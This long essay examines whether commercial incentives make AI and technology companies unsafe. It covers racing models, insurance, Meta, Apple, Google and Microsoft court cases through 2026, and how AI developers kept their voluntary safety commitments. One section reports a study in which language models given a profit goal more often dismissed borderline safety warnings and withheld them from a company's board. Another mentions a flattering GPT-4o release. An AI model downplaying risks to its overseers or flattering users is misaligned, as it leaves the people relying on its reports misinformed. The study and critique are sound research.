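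Trout expects private insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million. For larger policies, developers would have to set up a jointly owned insurer, or the government would have to force insurers to form a pool. Even $2 billion of cover is small compared with the accident in the example, and if priced accurately, it would make the delay worth only another $10 million to the firm. Most of the benefit would therefore have to come from the insurer's inspections and safety research, not its prices.

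Insurers have also priced unfamiliar risks badly. Trout's review finds that they cope fairly well with dangers they recognise but can't measure precisely, and can suffer ruinous losses from those they never considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. They struggle with harm that appears decades later, as with asbestos, and with deliberate misuse by criminals. Government officials would find many AI risks just as hard to assess, as Trout points out. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research.)

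Trout doesn't think limited assets are the industry's main problem. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. Competition between the companies seems to matter more.

### Racing to be first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how much safety competitors would choose if each wanted to build the first very powerful AI. They assume that:

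1. Each of n teams has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
2. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
3. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

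They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

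s = μ/(en)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, in which a team can move faster by skimping on safety. Suppose that no team knows how capable it or its rivals are, that capability and skimping on safety can affect the race equally, and that each team thinks a rival's win would be as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the teams mind a rival's win half as much, two teams choose total safety and the risk disappears, while with five teams it falls to 60%. The risk also falls when capability matters more to winning, because teams then gain less from skimping on safety.

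More surprisingly, the risk grows when teams know more about their abilities, rising from 50% to 67% for two teams with μ and e equal to 1. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind must give up nearly all its precautions to stay ahead. This doesn't necessarily count against publishing safety practices, since the information in the model is about ability, but tests for dangerous abilities reveal something about both ability and safety practices.

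*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. The teams still cut safety, even though the winner can't leave the damage to others, so requiring companies to pay for accidents would not solve this problem by itself.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the threat of disaster does not make companies slow down, however severe the disaster would be. If the winner gains enough, and a disaster would hit everyone no matter who caused it, a company that holds back gives up the prize without escaping the danger.

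These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the race ends when someone wins, and every precaution slows a team down. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may instead be a race that never ends. Being first may also be worth less than it seems, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

### How much the winner has to gain

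A game with two firms, A and B, shows why the size of the prize matters so much. Each firm can be careful or fast. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. So A goes fast whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 2, although both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because each does better by going fast even when it is certain the other will be careful.

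The payoff for speed against a careful rival could fall from 4 to 2.5 if, for instance, customers avoided a rushed product or rivals quickly copied it. Amodei's race to the top would have a similar effect if careful firms attracted the best engineers. A firm facing a careful rival would then get 3 for care and 2.5 for speed, so neither firm would want to abandon mutual care. But mutual speed would also be stable, because a firm that slowed down alone would drop from 2 to 1. The choice to be careful would therefore depend on trust, since A would expect to do better with care only if it thought there was more than a two-thirds chance that B would also be careful.

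Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely, and each has a place in this second game:

- High trust raises A's estimate that B will be careful.
- A larger shared gain from cooperation raises the 3.
- Less exposure to a rival who doesn't cooperate raises the 1.
- A smaller advantage from not cooperating lowers the 2.5.
- A larger shared loss when nobody cooperates lowers the 2.

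Changing any one of these four payoffs by half a point in the helpful direction lowers the confidence A needs from two-thirds to a half. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, suggest that companies correct misconceptions about AI development, work together on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight, and reward those who meet safety standards. Oversight is especially useful because it lets a company check that its rival is being careful.

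Nobody has measured the real payoffs of racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race. It argues that advocates of racing may overestimate the benefits, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race too.

Even if that is right, companies act on what their leaders believe the prize is worth. Trout observes that industry leaders describe the pursuit of AGI as a contest over humanity's future, which suggests that they think the prize is enormous. The company that moves fastest may also be the one that most underestimates the danger, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

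Bengio and colleagues report that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though evidence on how well these work over the long term is limited. They also note that a company that delays a model for more testing can lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Governments face a similar choice if they think safety rules would make their country fall behind.

### What a profit goal does to ambiguous warnings

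In the examples so far, firms know how dangerous their products are. In a real company, executives learn about danger from subordinates, and increasingly from AI systems that summarise documents for them. If those reports understate the risk, a company may take too little care even when an accident would cost it a great deal.

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested whether a profit goal changes what information language models pass on. Each of eight models acted as a financial assistant reporting to the chief financial officer and board of a fictional cleaning-products company. It read one of three documents containing a borderline warning. One showed workplace accidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters, another described near misses concentrated on one shift, and the third gave an eye-irritation score on the boundary between two legal categories. In every case,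 an expert at the company offered a reassuring interpretation.

In 3,600 trials, So varied only one paragraph of the instructions. Some trials omitted it. In others, it told the model that its main objective was to maximise profitability, and that it should neither raise routine matters nor miss serious ones. A third version also spelled out the costs of both mistakes. A panel of three language models, one of them also among the eight being tested, judged whether each answer dismissed the warning.

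The plain profit instruction increased dismissals by 6.8 percentage points and reduced the share of answers that recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. Spelling out the consequences of both mistakes raised that share only to 66.0%. The models nearly always acknowledged the risk in their written reasoning, but with a profit goal they more often used financial arguments to dismiss it and rated the same facts as less severe.

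Individual models differed widely from the average. OpenAI's o4-mini dismissed warnings 20.7 points more often under the plain instruction, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3 barely changed. A profit goal therefore doesn't always produce this behaviour, and a company could test for it before choosing a model.

Instructions that didn't mention profit also had this effect. In a further experiment with four models, instructions to maximise growth or efficiency raised dismissals by 9.7 points, and an instruction to use sound business judgment raised them by 7.2. An instruction to pursue safety made almost no difference. According to So, this is evidence that the models were not simply following orders, because the safety instruction would then have made them more cautious. But that instruction would also have made little difference if the models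 already put safety first when given no other goal.

The warnings were deliberately ambiguous, so dismissing one was not necessarily wrong. When the danger was obvious, such as an immediate fire hazard, every model reported it whatever its instructions. The main result held when So hid the models' reasoning from the judges, but one of five statistical checks, the one that accounted for the small sample of eight models, fell just short of the usual significance threshold. More capable models now exist, and longer reasoning may weaken the effect. In a small follow-up, letting o4-mini reason for longer cut the increase in dismissals from about 20 points to 3.

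## The record of large technology companies since 2016

Executives at large technology companies were getting ambiguous warnings from their own researchers long before they had language models. Leaks and lawsuits have since revealed some of those warnings and how the executives responded. Most of the cases concern whether a company was honest about harm it knew of, whether it obeyed orders, or whether it was competent. In a few others, a company held back although nobody had forced it to.

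### Instagram's research on teenagers

*Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) described internal research by Facebook, now Meta. In 2019 the company's researchers wrote on a slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Teenagers told the researchers they often felt addicted to Instagram and could not stop using it, even though they knew it was bad for them.

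Staff cited the research in a 2020 presentation to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. At a congressional hearing in March 2021, lawmakers asked Zuckerberg about children and mental health, and he answered that the research he had seen showed social apps can have benefits. Two senators then asked for the company's own studies, and Facebook sent them six pages that included none of the studies.

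The company's head of research replied to the newspaper in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021), which pointed out that the "one in three" were a third of the girls who already reported body image problems, not of all girls. In the same group, 22% said Instagram made them feel better about their bodies and 45.5% said it made no difference. On the other 11 problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with them said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Some findings came from only 40 teenagers, and none of the research measured causes.

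These corrections are fair, but the last one weakens Meta's defence as much as the accusation, because a girl's own account is no better evidence that Instagram helped her than that it harmed her. The corrections also don't explain why Facebook gave the senators nothing. Facebook told them that it kept its studies confidential so that staff could discuss them frankly. That concern is legitimate, since a company that expects its research to be used against it in court may stop doing research. Still, Facebook released two sets of slides within weeks of the newspaper describing them, so it could evidently tolerate their publication.

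The clearest evidence about motives comes from Facebook's test of hiding the number of likes on posts. Facebook found that this did not improve teenagers' well-being. According to Wells and colleagues, senior executives still argued for offering the option because the press and parents would take it as a sign that Instagram cared. But the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, said publicly that it hadn't changed much about how users felt. Facebook was therefore honest about the feature, even though it had launched it partly to improve its image.

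### The New Mexico and Los Angeles verdicts

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in 2023, and on 24 March 2026 a jury found that the company had made false or misleading statements about the safety of its platforms and had unfairly exploited children's inexperience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that jurors also concluded Meta had known it was damaging children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children. They imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, totaling $375 million, which implies 75,000 violations. The state had wanted more than $2 billion. Meta said it would appeal.

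The next day a Los Angeles jury decided a case brought by a 20-year-old woman, called KGM in court, who said that she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. She had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, not that it was the only cause. The jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in how they designed or ran their platforms. It also found that both knew the platforms could be dangerous for children and failed to warn users adequately. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70%.

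Meta answered that KGM had a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had named social media as the cause of her problems. Google said that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. AP reported that two of the 12 jurors consistently sided with the companies and that the law required only nine to agree. In June the judge refused to order a new trial. Meta filed its notice of appeal in July, and Google said that YouTube would appeal too, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

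The New Mexico verdict is better evidence about honesty than the Los Angeles verdict, because the state accused Meta of misleading the public. The Los Angeles verdict depends more on a disputed question of causation, and its facts concern one person's childhood and may not apply to other children.

Zuckerberg made the argument from profit to the Los Angeles jury when he asked why people would keep using the product if they weren't having a good experience. His company's research suggests an answer, since teenagers had said they kept using Instagram because they couldn't stop. Lawyers also showed the jury an internal document which argued that to "win big with teens" Meta had to bring them in as "tweens". KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes another internal document, in which 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to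 Instagram as to competing apps, even though Instagram's minimum age is 13. The argument from profit depends on unhappy customers leaving, which is less likely when a product is hard to put down.

### What the courts changed

In August a New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ruled without a jury that Meta had also created a public nuisance. States have used this old legal idea against polluters and tobacco companies. He compared Meta's platforms to a factory whose pollution spreads, because families, schools, hospitals and police had to deal with the consequences. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, most of it for treating young people, and to follow new safety rules for five years. Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports that Meta planned to appeal and had argued at trial that it had not interfered with any public right, such as the right to clean air or water.

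Biedscheid refused much of what the state wanted. He would not order Meta to change its recommendation algorithm, endless scrolling or autoplaying videos. He reasoned that such orders could violate Meta's right to free speech and Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. New Mexico's attorney general complained in Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) that the state had not updated its consumer protection act since 1970.

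A settlement three weeks later went further. Meta agreed with 51 attorneys general, by California's count, to limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default and to block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also accept an independent auditor and stop making misleading statements about its safety features, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The settlement ended a federal trial in its second week, after Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, had testified that Meta's internal studies found harmful experiences were much more common among young users than the company admitted, as NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reported. Meta denied the states' allegations.

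Meta's own announcement gives a different total cost, about $18 billion over ten years (Meta, 2026). Of that, $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and paying matching sums. If they adopt the limits, teenagers' time on each app falls to one hour a day. Meta explained that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another.

Meta is describing, from experience, the problem a careful firm has when a rival moves fast. This also gives Meta an excuse, since any firm can say it would do more if others went first. On either reading, the time limits don't seem to be the result of market pressure. Meta had introduced some automatic protections for teenagers in 2024, but it agreed to the time limits only after 29 states had taken it to trial.

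### Facebook's broken promise to the FTC

In 2012 Facebook accepted an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, to settle charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. The order forbade Facebook to misrepresent how far users could control their information. It also required the company to get users' clear consent before sharing anything more widely than their settings allowed, and to undergo regular assessments by an outside firm for 20 years.

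A personality quiz app collected data from the people who installed it and from their Facebook friends, most of whom did not know. The political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained the data, which covered up to 87 million people. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper in December 2015 and asked the firm to delete the data, but did not tell the affected users until 2018. In 2017 Facebook's outside assessor, PwC, found that the company's privacy controls were working well enough. The assessment covered a period in which Facebook already knew about Cambridge Analytica, which shows that outside auditors can miss important problems.

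In 2019 the FTC concluded that Facebook had broken the 2012 order by deceiving users about how much control they had over their personal information. Facebook settled without admitting the charges, paying $5 billion and accepting a stricter order that required Zuckerberg to certify compliance personally. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it too lenient, especially toward the executives.

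New Mexico brought a separate suit over the same scandal. In September 2026 a jury found more than 43 million violations of state law, and in October Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. According to the judgment, Facebook promised to notify users when an app misused their data and deliberately did not. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026) reports that Meta will appeal.

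Meta's appeal has some chance of success. Its lawyer argued that the jury never found that any New Mexican had seen the misleading statements or been harmed by them. The size of the penalty also depends heavily on the number of violations. Mathew calculated that state law would justify more than $219 billion, which exceeds Meta's 2025 revenue, before reducing the sum to $25 billion. Meta had asked for a limit of about $3.4 billion. International Business Times' *Meta Hit With Record $25 Billion Penalty in New Mexico* notes that the jurors also rejected part of the state's case, finding no proof of false claims about removing harmful content, including misinformation about COVID-19.

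### Fines in days of sales

Facebook's revenue in 2019 was $70.7 billion, so the FTC's record penalty came to 26 days of revenue. Meta, now much larger, took in $64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $696 million a day. At that rate, the 2026 decisions compare as follows.

| Decision | Meta's share | Equivalent in sales | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC penalty, 2019 | $5 billion | 26 days | Settled |
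| Los Angeles verdict, March 2026 | $4.2 million | 9 minutes | Meta has appealed |
| New Mexico child safety case, March and August 2026 | $942 million | 1.4 days | Meta said it would appeal |
| Settlement with the states, August 2026 | Up to $17 billion over ten years | 24 days | Approved |
| New Mexico privacy case, October 2026 | $25 billion | 36 days | Meta said it would appeal |

Measuring the penalties in days of sales understates their effect on shareholders, because most revenue goes to costs. The $25 billion equals 36 days of sales but about five months of Meta's 2025 profit. The August settlement also helped cut the company's operating income for the quarter by 37%. Still, *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (Business Today, 2026) cites an analyst, via Reuters, who expected little effect on the valuation of Meta, which is worth nearly $2 trillion.

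Neither measure shows whether a fine deters, which depends on how much the company gained from the conduct and how likely it was to have to pay. If a harmful feature earns $1 billion a year, and a court has an even chance of punishing the company after seven years, the penalty would have to exceed $14 billion before removing the feature at the start made financial sense. It would have to be somewhat higher if the company invested the money in the meantime. Nobody outside Meta knows the real figures, but the seven-year delay is realistic, because Facebook's researchers wrote their slide about body image in 2019 and the states settled in August 2026.

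American courts seem to have become less forgiving, judging by the size of the largest penalties. If the $25 billion penalty survives appeal, a company deciding today what to disclose would have much more reason to be candid than Facebook had in 2016. But executives who expect to leave before the verdict may care less than shareholders do.

### Apple's defiance and Google's monopolies

In 2021 a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, rejected most of the claims in Epic Games's suit against Apple, but ordered Apple to let app developers tell customers about cheaper ways to pay outside its App Store. The order took full effect in January 2024, after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Apple then allowed links to outside websites, but charged developers 27% of what customers spent after following one. Its usual commission was 30%, and developers also had to pay another company to process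 the payment, so the links saved them almost nothing.

In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers found Apple in contempt for wilfully disobeying the court. Internal documents showed that Phil Schiller, a senior executive, had argued for complying, but that the chief executive, Tim Cook, had sided with the finance team. She also found that a vice-president of finance had lied under oath, and asked prosecutors to consider criminal charges. Apple appealed, and in December 2025 the appeals court upheld the contempt finding but told her to reconsider her ban on Apple charging any commission.

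Apple's case is probably the most troubling of these for anyone who hopes to control a company by law. Apple knew about the order, had excellent lawyers and was in no financial difficulty. It argued that the order did not forbid a commission, and the appeals court agreed that Apple could charge something. But a company that interprets a rule so that it has to change as little as possible will do the same with a rule about AI. Schiller was right to object inside the company, but he was overruled.

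In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, partly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google spent $26.3 billion on these payments in 2021. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had also illegally monopolised parts of the technology that places advertisements on websites. Google replied that people choose its products because they are better, and it appealed Mehta's ruling.

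Mehta's remedies were milder than the Justice Department wanted. In September 2025 he banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he let it keep its Chrome browser and continue paying for default placement. He explained his restraint partly by noting that AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. He also extended the ban on exclusive deals to Gemini, Google's chatbot, so that Google could not use the same contracts to dominate AI.

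The evidence on honesty in these cases is less well known. For years Google set employees' chats to delete automatically after a day, including chats it had a legal duty to keep, and it trained staff in what not to write down. Judge Mehta criticised the practice but did not punish Google for it. Google's handling of records matters more to an outside assessor of AI systems than its monopoly does, because the assessor will depend on the records a developer chooses to keep.

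### Microsoft's stolen key

A company with good intentions can still fail to keep its customers' data secure. In 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge proof of identity and open customers' mailboxes. They read email at 22 organisations, including that of the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, reported on the attack in 2024. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture was inadequate. The stolen key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it long before the attack. But the company had stopped replacing such keys in 2021, after a replacement caused an outage, and had not yet built a system to replace them automatically. Other large cloud providers had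 safeguards that Microsoft lacked.

The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion, using detailed activity logs for which Microsoft charged extra. Customers on cheaper plans had little chance of seeing the same signs. Microsoft then agreed to give more customers these logs at no extra cost. In September 2023 the company published a likely explanation of how the hackers had obtained the key. By November it had admitted to the Board that this explanation was inaccurate, but it corrected it publicly only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. How the hackers obtained the key remains unknown.

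Microsoft's response was better than Meta's or Apple's. Its president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility before Congress for every failing in the Board's report. The company told staff to put security ahead of new features, made part of senior executives' pay depend on it, and assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the work. These are large commitments, and no court had ordered them. (Microsoft did have government customers to keep.)

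Microsoft's competence at security remained in doubt after its reforms. In July 2025, hackers broke into organisations around the world through a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, that the company's first patch had not fully fixed. The Trump administration had dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board that January, so the experts who had found the original problems with Microsoft's security never reviewed the reforms.

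### When companies held back, and what it cost them

Large technology companies have also done things that a purely selfish firm might not. In 2018 Google decided not to sell general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked through the risks of misuse. Microsoft turned down a Californian police force that wanted the technology in its cars and body cameras. During the protests over police violence in June 2020, IBM left the general facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police. Amazon planned to pause sales for a year but later extended the pause indefinitely.

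This doesn't seem to have been much of a sacrifice. Facial recognition for the police was a tiny part of these companies' revenue, and an Oregon sheriff's office that Amazon liked to present as a model customer paid it only a few dollars a month. Facebook had more at stake in 2021, when it shut down the system that recognised faces in users' photographs and deleted data on more than a billion people. But it had recently agreed to pay $650 million to users in Illinois, where the law required their consent to facial recognition. Those decisions show that companies will give up a doubtful product when it earns little or has become a legal burden.

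Security research is a better example of help for outsiders. Since 2014, a Google team called Project Zero has searched for unknown flaws in widely used software, including Apple's and Microsoft's. It reports each flaw privately to the software's maker and normally allows 90 days for a fix before publishing details. Rivals' customers get safer products without paying Google. Google benefits too, because its own users rely on iPhones and Windows. The team is also small and costs Google little by its standards. This is roughly what we would expect from the profit argument when work helps both a company and its rivals.

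Apple took a larger risk over encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple refused because the same software could open other phones, and fought the order publicly until the FBI found another way in. In 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption in Britain rather than build a way around it.

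Privacy is one of Apple's selling points, however, so fighting governments over it may have been good for business. China was a harder test, because it accounted for about a fifth of Apple's sales in 2018. That year Apple complied with Chinese law by moving Chinese customers' cloud data, and the keys to it, to a data centre run by a state-owned company. Apple argued that it had to obey the law of the countries where it operates. This is a serious argument, but Apple had resisted it in a country where doing so was safer.

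Encryption also harms some people. Child protection groups object that it stops companies from detecting child abuse, and New Mexico sued Meta partly for failing to detect such abuse. So even if Apple and Meta defend encryption at some disadvantage to themselves, not everyone will count this in their favour.

None of these examples shows a company giving up a main source of revenue to protect outsiders. The public record since 2016 doesn't contain an obvious case either, though one may have gone unnoticed.

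### Lawsuits are a biased sample

People who distrust AI companies often cite this record, particularly that of social media. Their opponents object that courts mostly see bad behaviour. Nobody sues a company for heeding a warning or obeying an order, so a list of judgments cannot show how often a company misbehaves.

Companies also win cases, but those victories get less attention. In July 2026 a Florida teenager dropped his claim against Meta days before trial without receiving any payment (Duffy, 2026, *Florida teen drops addiction case against Meta ahead of second 'bellwether' trial*). In November a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts (Law360, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). In November 2025 Meta defeated the FTC's attempt to have it declared a monopolist.

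The sample is also biased in the other direction, because settlements keep some bad conduct out of sight. Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snap all settled with two teenagers whose case was due to go to trial in Los Angeles in autumn 2026. Snap's settlement spared its chief executive from testifying, according to UA.News' *Snap settles lawsuit over alleged harm to teenagers’ mental health*. According to Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*, there were more than 3,300 similar cases in California's state courts and another 2,400 in federal court. Most of the evidence in those cases may never become public.

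Because of this bias, lawsuits are nearly useless for estimating how often companies conceal harm. But a handful of proven cases is enough to show that even rich, well-advised companies with famous names sometimes do it. That is more relevant to powerful AI than the exact frequency, since a developer that is honest about 99 dangerous models but conceals the hundredth could still cause a disaster.

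### Advertising and subscriptions

Social media companies sell advertisements, so they earn more when people stay longer. Frontier developers earn much of their money from subscriptions and from businesses that pay for what they use. A subscriber who chats all night pays the same fee as one who asks two questions a day, and costs more to serve. This is probably the best reason to think that AI companies will treat their users better than Instagram did.

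But the difference is shrinking. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for American users on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised that advertisers would not influence the answers and that it would not aim to maximise the time people spend on ChatGPT. In most countries, Meta has since December 2025 used people's conversations with its AI to choose which advertisements they see.

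A company can also reward attention without selling advertisements. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and withdrew it within days. It later explained that it had given users' thumbs-up ratings more influence over training, and had released the model because users in early trials liked it, although some expert testers felt something was off. Any subscription business wants customers to keep coming back, and a flattering chatbot may achieve this as well as endless scrolling does.

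The two industries overlap most in companion chatbots, which act as a friend or a romantic partner. Reuters found that Meta's internal documents had permitted its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Biedscheid's order in August forbade such conversations with children in New Mexico, so the lawyers who sued over Instagram's design are already dealing with Meta's AI.

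Families have also sued over deaths. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself in 2024 blamed his relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. Character.AI and Google settled her case and several others in January 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. According to UA.News, by late 2026 state attorneys general had also sued OpenAI over the risks ChatGPT's design poses to children. These claims are allegations rather than findings, and causation is at least as hard to establish here as it was in Los Angeles.

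OpenAI has so far been more honest than Facebook was. In October 2025 it published an estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Facebook's comparable figures came out through a leak. But OpenAI was already facing the Raines' lawsuit when it published, so the Instagram cases may partly explain its openness.

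The advertising objection also covers only part of the record. Microsoft, which sells software by subscription, left a key unchanged for years. Apple, which sells devices and takes a commission, defied a court to protect that commission. Neither company did so because it needed to keep teenagers scrolling.

### New companies and old ones

OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and it would be unfair to hold either responsible for what Meta knew about Instagram in 2019. Their leaders also warn publicly that the AI industry could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and Zuckerberg never spoke that way about social media. In this respect they don't look much like executives who play down a study of body image.

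The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the AI companies. A developer risks little by warning about AI in general, and the warning may even make its product sound impressive. Admitting a problem with a particular model can lose a developer customers and expose it to lawsuits, and only this kind of admission resembles what Facebook failed to do.

The older technology companies are also involved in frontier AI. Google develops it, Google and Amazon have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI. Google's past treatment of evidence therefore bears directly on whether a frontier developer can be trusted, although it involved different managers and products. For Anthropic and OpenAI, it mainly shows what commercial pressure has done to other companies. Facebook was only eight years old when it accepted the FTC's order, younger than OpenAI is now.

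In one respect, the history of social media may understate the risk from AI. Social media's harms built up slowly and in public, among millions of users whom researchers could study. Even so, American courts did not impose limits until 2026 on a product whose makers had written down their worries in 2019. A frontier developer may replace its best model several times a year. If it hid a model's dangerous ability for as long as Facebook kept its research private, the model would be long out of date before a jury heard about it.

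## What AI developers promised and what they did

Courts move much more slowly than frontier developers, so for now people must judge the developers largely by their promises. Most of these are voluntary commitments, which no law requires a company to make or keep.

### When a promise counts as kept

A developer that promises never to release a model with "severe" risks can release almost anything if it doesn't define "severe". A promise to protect its models from theft is clearer, but only its own staff can see the security measures. If it promises to stop training when a model reaches a certain level of danger, it can raise that level or delete the promise shortly before a model reaches it.

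Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the draft safety framework of xAI, Elon Musk's company, set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. In August it published the final framework without those thresholds. Removing them from a draft is easier to excuse than releasing Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report their tests, after xAI had committed to sharing its test results.

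A company should change a promise if it learns that it set a threshold in the wrong place. But people may have relied on the old promise when they took a job, bought a product or decided not to press for a law. They have a fair complaint if the company changes it without notice or explanation.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included letting outsiders attack their models to find flaws, reporting what the models could and could not do, and protecting the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model.

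Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence on each. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%, or 16 indicators out of 30. OpenAI did best with 25 (83%) and Apple worst with four (13%). The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights. Their average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

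A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of action, but the company may still have acted. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping anyone break in.

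The high scores may also be misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, but many of them make no models that produce either. Meta got its point for protecting children by working with two child protection organisations, though it later lost the New Mexico child safety case.

Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps sell them. None satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology and its limits. This roughly fits the argument from profit. It also suggests that some companies would have done much of what they did without promising anything, and Wang and colleagues could not measure how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour.

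Some of the promises were very weakly worded. The July 2023 text covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company that never took the lead had promised almost nothing. The September version instead used the company's own best model as the benchmark. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies make more precise promises and publicly report how they have carried them out.

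### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a more specific promise. Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, each would publish a safety framework setting out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. When *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* appeared in September 2024, only four companies had published one, and another 13 had promised to. Stelling and colleagues later found frameworks from 12 companies and named six signatories that had published none, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai).

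Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

A company that adopted the best provision from the 12 frameworks for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest for governance (who makes decisions and who can object to them), where the combined best provisions score 75% and the median company scores 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have used similar governance rules for decades, so low-scoring companies can't easily claim that nobody knows how to write them.

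The companies have a better excuse on risk analysis, where even the combined best provisions score only 39%. No company defined the level of risk it would accept in terms an outsider could check, possibly because nobody yet knows how to measure such risks well.

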